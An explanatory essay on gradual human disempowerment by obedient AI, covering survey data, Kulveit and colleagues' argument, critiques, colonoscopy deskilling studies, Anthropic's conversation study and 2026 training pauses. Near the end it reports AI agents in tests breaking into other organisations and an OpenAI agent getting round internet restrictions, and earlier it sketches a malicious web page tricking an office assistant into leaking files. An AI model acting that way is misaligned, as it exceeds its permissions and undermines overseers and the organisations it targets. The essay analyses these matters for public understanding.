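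People answer differently when surveys ask about their private lives. The World Values Survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much "freedom of choice and control" they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. Ronald Inglehart and colleagues reported in 2008 that ratings had risen in most countries with a long enough record, using data going back to 1981. Gallup asks whether people are satisfied with their "freedom to choose what you do with your life", and in recent years about 80% of people in the typical country have said yes.

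Constant thought modern people had gained freedom in their own lives while losing their say in public affairs. The surveys of many countries since the 1980s partly fit this, but the United States in recent years doesn't, because Americans have become less satisfied with their personal freedom too. According to Gallup, 91% were satisfied in 2006, 79% in 2013 and about 72% in 2024. Satisfaction isn't the same as freedom, though, and some of these people may have been reacting to particular laws or to the party in power.

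People's sense of influence also does not measure their actual influence. Between 1960 and 1968, more Americans came to say that they had no say, even though a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote hardly changed and many Black Americans in the South gained a vote that officials had previously denied them.

### Other explanations for the trends

Specialisation changes slowly, so it can't explain a rise of 14 percentage points in eight years. The Vietnam War and riots in American cities are much more likely causes. Trust in government also follows events. In 1958, 73% of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, and in September 2025 only 17% did. Trust fell steeply during Vietnam and Watergate, and it jumped for a while after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although work had not become less specialised.

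Several slower changes happened alongside specialisation:

- *Wealth.* Richer people can afford more choices. Inglehart and colleagues credited the rise in felt freedom to economic growth, along with democratisation and greater social tolerance.
- *Education.* People with more schooling tend to feel more able to influence politics. The share of American adults with a degree rose from about 8% in 1960 to well over a third, which should have made people feel they had more say, so something else must have outweighed it.
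- *Inequality.* If the affluent have more influence, a growing gap between them and everyone else could make other people feel ignored. But American inequality began its long rise after the sharpest loss of felt influence.
- *Media.* Television and then the internet showed people far more of their politicians' failures, which could lower trust even if politicians behaved no worse than before.

America's population has also nearly doubled since 1960, which dilutes each vote no matter how specialised people's work is. Nobody has a good yearly measure of specialisation to compare with the surveys, because counts of job titles don't show how narrow the jobs are.

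Comparing people within one country would be a better test, since they share the same government and news. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler came close to testing Smith's claim about narrow workers this way. They interviewed 3,101 American men in 1964 and nearly 700 of them again ten years later, asking in detail about their work and giving them problems that required flexible thinking. Men who thought more flexibly tended to move into more complex work, but complex work also seemed to make men think somewhat more flexibly, even after Kohn and Schooler allowed for how flexibly the men had thought in 1964. This supports Smith's idea that work shapes the mind. But a specialised job can be complex, as a surgeon's is, so the harm seems to come from simple, closely supervised work rather than from specialisation itself.

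## What the question implies for long-run control of AI

Specialisation made jobs narrower, but people still had to do them, which may change with AI. People could lose the ability to decide where their society goes even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. Most warnings about losing control to AI are instead about systems that disobey the people who run them.

Suppose a thousand companies each tell an AI system to cut costs, and every system does so by replacing most of the staff. The companies then find that their customers, who used to work for the other companies, have much less to spend. No manager wanted this result, but each controls only her own company's system. Any of them could rehire her own staff, though she would then have higher costs than her 999 rivals.

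### A person, a group and humanity

Chin and colleagues ask whether the control at stake is that of an individual, a coordinated group such as a company or government, or humanity. The same AI system can increase one kind of control and reduce another. If a tax office uses AI to find unpaid tax, the government may get better at reaching its goals, but a kitchen fitter who can't find out why the system flagged him has less control than before.

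People can lose control without AI gaining it, as Chin and colleagues argue. When thousands of firms rely on models from the same few companies, one flaw could leave all of them unable to do their work without giving anyone else control. A court that receives more fabricated evidence than it can check will struggle to reach reliable verdicts, even though no AI system has taken it over.

Humanity is the hardest case because it has no government and no agreed aims. Even so, Chin and colleagues count the phase-out of CFCs as an example of humanity in control, since people noticed the ozone layer thinning, agreed on a ban and carried it out. They compare control in general to a shepherd with a sheepdog, who doesn't command each sheep but still gets the flock where he wants it. By the same reasoning, people wouldn't have to direct every AI system to steer their future. But even if AI systems followed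 every instruction, people could still end up with a disastrous outcome if they couldn't see it coming.

### How people could lose influence to obedient AI

The best-known argument that this could happen comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In order, its main steps are:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people at least some of what they want. People bring this about partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The rest comes from implicit alignment, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they can't run without people's work and cooperation.
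2. AI removes the need for people's work. Companies and governments that keep people in the process become slower and more expensive than rivals that don't.
3. Deliberate control then weakens too, because much of it relied on the same need. People who earn less have less to spend, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs does no damage.
4. The economy, the state and culture push one another further from what people want.
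5. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and can't undo the change.

The economy is the clearest example of how much depends on people's work. Consumer spending is about 70% of America's GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most companies therefore sell to people who earned their money at other companies. If AI does the work, that money goes to whoever owns the AI, unless the government redistributes it.

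People might welcome the change at first. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over every task. People would then have the least reason to object while they still had leverage. Young people might also stop training for work they expect AI to do, which would make them easier to replace.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, which would remove this limit. AI could also follow existing bad incentives more effectively. For example, a media company that earns money from attention could use AI to learn what each viewer finds hardest to turn off.

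Companies can influence both the state, which might otherwise restrain them, and public opinion, which might otherwise restrain the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same.

In a mild outcome, people grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks. In a severe one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that the comfortable period could last a long time and that the danger would come when some basic resource ran short. He put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. This is his personal judgement, and he also thinks AI might seize power by faster means. In *Gradual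 disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

### From taxes on wages to citizens' voice

Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages. It has a good reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to work. If half the workers went on strike, it would lose 35% of its revenue until the strike ended.

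AI then takes over most of the work. Taxes on wages bring in £10 of every £100 the government collects, and taxes on AI companies' profits bring in £80. The same strike now costs the government £5. A training course that used to pay for itself, because the people who took it earned more and paid more tax, may now lose money. The government has more to fear from a few AI companies threatening to move abroad than from millions of its citizens.

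Citizens still have the vote. But a government that wanted to ban protests or postpone an election once risked angering the people whose taxes funded it. That risk is now much smaller because the government, roughly like an ancient ruler with a silver mine, depends much less on their taxes.

Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this could make the political problem worse. Citizens would get nearly all their income from a government that no longer relied on them for money, and they may hesitate to protest against it.

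The weakest step in this argument is the link between paying taxes and having a say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with the overall argument, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he doubts that taxes matter much. Pensioners, for example, pay little tax on wages, and politicians still court them because they vote. Norway's citizens kept their say after the state found oil. Mowshowitz thinks people's ability to rebel or refuse to work matters more. If he is right, people could lose their say even in a country that never changed its taxes.

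Norway is only a partial guide to how well voting works when citizens lack economic leverage, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and oil has never made every citizen's work unnecessary at once.

### Two readings of history

On one reading of history, people have long been handing over skills and decisions to systems they don't understand, and AI is the next step. Chin and colleagues give this reading some support by saying that people could lose control, in their sense, long before advanced AI. But they also argue that losing a skill can leave people better off. For example, few people can now light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they can easily buy matches.

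To establish this reading, researchers would need to show that people had more control over long-run outcomes when they depended less on one another, and that growing dependence caused the decline. Most of the evidence doesn't show this. Foragers had a large say in decisions whose effects soon faded, and a voter's chance of deciding an election is tiny because there are so many voters. The growth of patent teams is better evidence, but it concerns inventors rather than citizens.

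On the other reading, AI reverses the past pattern. Specialisation made people depend on strangers, but it also made employers and rulers depend on them. Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. This reading needs evidence for three claims:

- *Rulers gave people a say because they needed them.* The British miners and the Belgian general strike of 1893 support this. Kulveit and colleagues add South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments educated their workers and the countries became democracies about two generations later. But China has also educated its workers and remains a dictatorship.
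- *People lose their say when rulers stop needing them.* The ancient data on revenue and the research on oil point this way, but both are open to dispute. They also understate the possible effect of AI, because every government so far has needed somebody's work. Even Qatar's rulers need foreign workers.
- *AI will replace people in nearly all work.* Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others. No amount of history can show whether this will happen again, because it depends on what AI becomes able to do and how cheaply.

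The two readings are compatible because they concern dependence in opposite directions. Specialisation increased dependence in both directions. The kitchen fitter needed the power company, which needed its engineers and customers. AI could make people depend even more on companies and governments that hardly depend on them. In the example of the three goods, this happened when D's machine began to supply everything.

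The reversal has better evidence, although its third claim is a forecast. Discouragingly, it implies that teaching people more about the systems they rely on would not be enough, because a miner who understands everything about the machine that replaces him still has nothing to withhold.

### Resistance

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers who would not fight back. Workers have often resisted machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising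 than the Luddites were.

Jedlička also thinks people's responses to the advanced AI they expect could become strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives. He calls this point a "social singularity". A warning that people will lose their influence could then prove false because people believed it. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for example, may protect workers more than the United States does, so people might not lose influence everywhere at once.

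The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, which they call people's last resort, but say little about who would organise them or when. They argue that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and to replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise refuse to fire on a crowd. They also reply that if countries took different paths, those that held back might fall behind, leaving states whose people had the least influence with the most powerful economies. This is the selection between groups that Dafoe described.

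Duvenaud goes further and suggests that resistance could lead to people losing their freedom. If 30 or 40% of adults had no job and spent their days blocking roads, he told Wiblin, the state would have to stop them or collapse. Today the state has to let people move freely so that they can get to work, but that reason would no longer apply if they had no jobs.

Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that events could follow the gradual path for years before a revolt interrupted them. His argument gives good reason to expect a more turbulent transition than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not necessarily a different outcome.

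People whom AI has already replaced have the strongest reason to resist, but those who still have jobs have the most leverage. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, if people with jobs are willing to strike on behalf of those without, as the railwaymen were for the miners in 1925. The order in which AI replaces people also matters. If it replaces accountants long before soldiers, a government facing protests by accountants will still depend on human soldiers being willing to obey.

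### Owners and voters

The economist Tyler Cowen, whose objections Mowshowitz quotes and answers, doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power. He expects people to own the AI systems, with ownership fairly widespread. If the systems obey their owners and the profits go to people, it isn't obvious what humanity would have lost.

Mowshowitz replies that owners won't stay in charge for long, because an AI system that has to wait for a person's approval will lose to one that doesn't. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a company board that overrules its AI system, after which the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was much better. The directors keep the legal right to decide, but using it becomes increasingly expensive. The shareholders Berle and Means studied had also lost the power to decide, yet companies generally kept making money for them. Owners of AI might likewise give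 up control and keep the income.

Duvenaud fears they would eventually lose the income as well. He compares them to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but missed out on most of the new wealth. The comparison is suggestive but weak. The aristocrats fell behind because their wealth was in land rather than industry. Some who did invest in industry, such as the Duke of Bridgewater with his coal mines and canal, did very well. Someone with shares in every AI company wouldn't have the same problem.

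His better point is that owners who produce nothing, and who don't understand the economy that supports them, would have to rely on others to respect and enforce their property rights. But he concedes to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share forever.

Voters might keep control through the law even if owners didn't. Duvenaud expects every party to promise to protect people's jobs and then break the promise, because slowing automation would weaken the country against its rivals. As an example, he notes that no country held a referendum before building nuclear weapons. His argument is convincing for armies and industries that compete abroad, but less so for schools, courts and care homes, where a country could insist on employing people without losing a war, though it would have to pay for them.

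Legal control by owners would also not give most people control. If a few hundred people owned nearly all the AI systems, and the systems obeyed them perfectly, humanity would still be in charge in a sense, but the kitchen fitter would have no more say than if the systems had taken over.

### What people had to lose

Cowen also objects that humans were never in control. Mowshowitz agrees that no single body was in charge but replies that people's preferences, though unequally weighted, have shaped events more than anything else. Rulers also needed people's cooperation, and people could eventually change or replace a system that failed them badly enough.

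In the terms used here, people mostly had blocking power rather than steering power. They couldn't choose the course of history, but they could make some courses too difficult or risky for those in charge to pursue. The claim that AI might take away this blocking power is more defensible than the claim that it might take away a power humanity once had to decide where to go.

Even so, this protection was never very strong. China's government survived the famine of the Great Leap Forward, although it needed peasants to grow its food. Mowshowitz notes that many dictators have treated their people terribly while depending on their work. Needing people's work probably limits how badly rulers can treat them, but that limit can still allow very bad treatment. Democratic institutions have done much more for the people who have them.

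Cowen also argues that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society that united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite in this way. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to unite against people either. Mowshowitz answers that they wouldn't need to. In the earlier example, the thousand companies put people out of work without ever agreeing to do so.

### Using narrow AI systems

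Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. Some of their proposals would limit AI's influence, for example by requiring people to oversee critical decisions. Such limits often mean giving up some of the benefits of AI, and the more people give up, the more they have to gain by getting round the limits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these limits mostly to delay the problem.

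One possible way to limit AI systems is to make them specialised too. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, suggest that organisations combine several narrow systems instead of relying on one that can do everything. Each system would have limited skills, information and permissions, and people could monitor the messages between systems.

Suppose an AI office assistant can read private files, open unfamiliar web pages and send messages outside the company. A malicious web page could then trick it into sending the files to a stranger. If one system reads the files, another browses the web and a third sends messages, the attacker has to get past all three. People can also find out more easily which part failed. Different people could own or supervise different parts, which would make it harder for one company to control everything.

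Hyland and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Narrow systems offer less general ability for the same computing power, and coordinating them takes extra work. Some tasks, such as open-ended research, are hard to divide. Many narrow systems can also behave unexpectedly when they interact, and the system that assigns the tasks could become as powerful as the single system it was meant to replace.

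This proposal could give operators more control over their AI, but it wouldn't make people harder to replace. Five narrow systems can take over an accounts department as completely as one general system can. The systems would depend on one another, like the workers in Smith's pin factory, and not on the staff they had replaced.

People would gain leverage only if the law reserved some of the roles for them, such as approving large payments. Mowshowitz doubts this would work for long. The people giving approval would know that the AI's judgement was better than theirs and that their employer might replace them if they slowed things down.

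### Helping people bargain, own and cope without AI

AI could also help citizens directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, better tools for forecasting the effects of policies, and rules requiring AI systems to produce work people can understand. A delegate that could explain a tax bill in two minutes would weaken Downs's argument for rational ignorance, because voters could inform themselves with almost no effort. Delegates could also help thousands of people find one another and agree on what to demand.

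But the voter would have to trust the delegate, and perhaps the company that made it, about things she couldn't check. Chin and colleagues cite research on a similar problem: people who used AI to detect misinformation became worse at detecting it once they lost the tool. Better advice also wouldn't change her chance of deciding the election. Good organisers help people bargain, but those people still need something the other side wants.

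Spreading ownership would give people an income that didn't depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on revenue from AI, while Hyland and colleagues want many different people to own parts of the AI systems themselves. Shares a person owns outright are probably safer than a payment that each new government can cut, although a government can seize shares too. Owners also need votes that affect decisions, or they will end up like the shareholders whom managers ignored.

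Mowshowitz supports taxing AI but thinks it will be hard to tell which income comes from AI once most people work under its direction. Duvenaud worries that people who all live on a fixed pot of money would have a reason to silence one another, because each group could gain only at the others' expense. He admits they might instead join forces to demand a bigger pot.

People could also keep the ability to manage without AI. Chin and colleagues advise organisations to introduce AI in small, reversible steps, and to plan how to keep the abilities they would need if they had to withdraw it. A water company, for example, could have its engineers run the pumps by hand for one week a year. This would be expensive, because the company would be paying for skills it rarely used, and a rival that didn't do the same could charge less.

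The expense might be worthwhile for leverage as well as safety. In 1926 the British government could outlast the miners because it had stockpiled coal. A country that could run its water, power and hospitals without AI for several months would be in a similar position with its AI suppliers. If it could last only two days, it would probably have to accept whatever terms they offered.

Skills are hard to stockpile because people have to keep practising them. When the payments company Klarna decided that it had gone too far in replacing its customer-service staff with AI, it could go back to hiring because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. If nobody had trained for that work for twenty years, Klarna would have had no one to hire.

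## What AI use shows so far

Klarna could go back to human customer service because it had money for wages, managers who could organise the work and plenty of applicants who knew how to do it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses much the same three conditions to test whether delegating work to AI threatens human control. People may keep the legal right to take the work back, but that right is of little use if they no longer have the knowledge, resources or organisation to manage without the system.

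Suppose a hospital uses AI to read 1,000 scans a day and employs five radiologists, who could each read 50 a day without it. If the AI fails, the radiologists still know how to read scans, but there are only enough of them to read 250 a day. The hospital could recover by hiring more radiologists, as long as somebody has kept training them.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation is not in itself a loss of control, since people delegate all the time and later change their minds. They offer no scale or threshold, so the test is qualitative. It also detects dependence of any kind. No rich country could manage without electricity for a month, yet few people think they have lost control to the power grid. A failed test is a reason to ask who could exploit the dependence.

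ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nearly all the evidence on everyday use of AI covers less than four years. This evidence can show whether people are still able to change course, but a few years is too short to show a long-run trend.

### Doctors without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed without this help after they had got used to it.

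Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The system then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study covered 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and compared roughly the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
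|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The last row of the table is puzzling. An earlier randomised trial found that this device raised detection by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed, doctors should have found adenomas in about 34% of examinations with AI on (28.4 × 1.2), but they found them in only 25%. Something seems to have lowered detection even with AI on. Perhaps the doctors had started to look less carefully whether or not they had AI, which would support the worry about skill. But hurried doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would produce the same pattern.

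The doctors may well have been hurried. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests the heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission.

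Two other details make the result less alarming. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would be expected if their early results were partly luck. Doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate as before, about 0.06 per examination.

A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For beginners, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. Once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, that final figure was indistinguishable from the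 beginners' starting rate, so their improvement with AI apparently did not last.

This trial has weaknesses too. Three of the seven beginners did 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using AI. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, which is not much smaller than the Polish one.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not others, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it entirely and had months to return to their old habits. If that explains the difference, AI may change how carefully doctors look without destroying their ability to look carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research on colonoscopy inconsistent.

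On this evidence, delegation in colonoscopy is still easy to reverse, because the doctors can examine patients without AI and a hospital can switch it off. Reversal will be harder with doctors who never learned to work without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations than those who learned conventionally. That is mildly reassuring, but the study included only six doctors.

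### Handing over beliefs and decisions

A doctor who relies on AI to find a polyp still knows what she wants to find. People who ask an AI system whether to leave their husband may be handing over more than a skill. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, during one week in December 2025. The study distinguishes three ways in which a conversation could leave someone less in charge of their own life:

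- *Beliefs.* The AI could distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- *Values.* The user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
- *Actions.* The user lets the AI take decisions that ought to reflect their own values, or write the words for them, as when someone sends a partner a message that Claude composed.

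Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential", because a transcript rarely reveals what a user truly values or did next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. At a rate of 0.076%, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases of distorted belief.

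Some conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against their own values. Several users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because they leave out users who had regrets but didn't come back to say so.

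Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still held them. The reversibility test does not account for this, because it measures whether people could reverse a decision but not whether they would ever see a reason to. Someone who wrongly believes that her colleagues are spying on her has the knowledge and resources to stop consulting Claude but does not want to.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that trained its AI purely on users' approval might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented prompts to test one of the models that score answers during Claude's training. Choosing the answers this model scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

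The rates of troubling conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The rise could reflect a change in who leaves ratings. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are troubling and 400 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model makes no mistakes and those 400 users stop leaving ratings, the troubling share rises from 5% to over 8%, although nobody is relying on AI more than before. Sharma and colleagues mention this among several possible explanations and don't claim to know the cause.

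Anthropic was studying its own product, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. Two of the four authors worked there when they wrote the study, which might have given them a reason to prefer low numbers. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already argued in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which they co-wrote, that people could lose their influence because of AI. Claude models also rated the conversations. Their ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated a moderate case as mild would still count as agreeing. The researchers published their prompts, which other companies could use to check their own systems.

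Most of this concerns people's control over their own lives, but one of the study's examples also involves collective control. Someone asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and the comment misstates her view. One such comment makes little difference, but if thousands of people used the same model and it skewed their views in the same direction, officials would get a false picture of what the public wanted. The study has no data on how often this happens.

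Nearly all these users could stop using Claude tomorrow and lose little. The exceptions are people who rely on it to get through the day. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed, so they had nobody to go back to.

### Research led by AI

AI companies are also delegating the work of building AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, so "leads" overstates Claude's independence. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed.

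Two figures six months apart give very little basis for a forecast. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, while steady exponential growth reaches it before the end of 2026. The share could also stop rising at 40% because the remaining work is harder to hand over.

How much control people keep depends on what supervision involves. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the result. Otherwise approval is largely a formality. Suppose an engineer checks 20 pieces of code a day and spends 20 minutes on each. If AI triples the amount of code and the company hires no more reviewers, she has less than seven minutes for each piece. She can still reject any of them, but she is much less likely to notice which ones she should reject.

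Anthropic's researchers could presumably still take the work back, since they led almost all of it in February and are unlikely to have forgotten how. But they would work more slowly, and a company racing its rivals may be unwilling to accept that. In this case, the obstacle to reversing delegation is competition, of the kind Dafoe described, rather than lost skill.

### Young workers

If AI is reducing people's leverage, the first signs may appear in hiring. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI is putting people out of work across the economy; the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

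Other research has found hardly any effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and detected no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Their data end in 2024, when the tools were weaker. The study also mainly followed people who already had jobs, and an employer can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay of existing staff. The American gap may also have other causes, such as higher interest rates and a correction after technology companies overhired during the pandemic.

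Even if AI caused the gap, that wouldn't mean all workers had lost leverage. A senior programmer may become harder to replace for a while if nobody is training her successor. Firms that hire no 22-year-olds now would run short of experienced people in the 2040s, and none of these studies has run nearly long enough to show that.

### Pauses and promises

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". These employees probably have more leverage than almost any other workers, because AI companies compete fiercely to hire them. The letter gave them a voice, but to attempt blocking they would have had to refuse to work, as the miners did in 1912. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress.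 The essay may have been a response to pressure from staff, but its similar title is weak evidence of that.

The companies did pause some of their work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

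These pauses are clear examples of blocking. They also pass the reversibility test, since both companies were able to stop. But few customers depend on a model in training, so stopping was easier than it would be for a system that runs hospitals or payrolls. The companies also stopped only their own work. A pause can delay a technology, which may be valuable, but it becomes steering only if people use the delay to choose a different course and their rivals go along.

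The White House accord of 29 September comes closer to an attempt to steer long-run outcomes. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It has no penalty like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries that stayed out, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk little except harm to its reputation.

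On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord was then five days old, and no auditor had yet had the chance to object to a company's plans.
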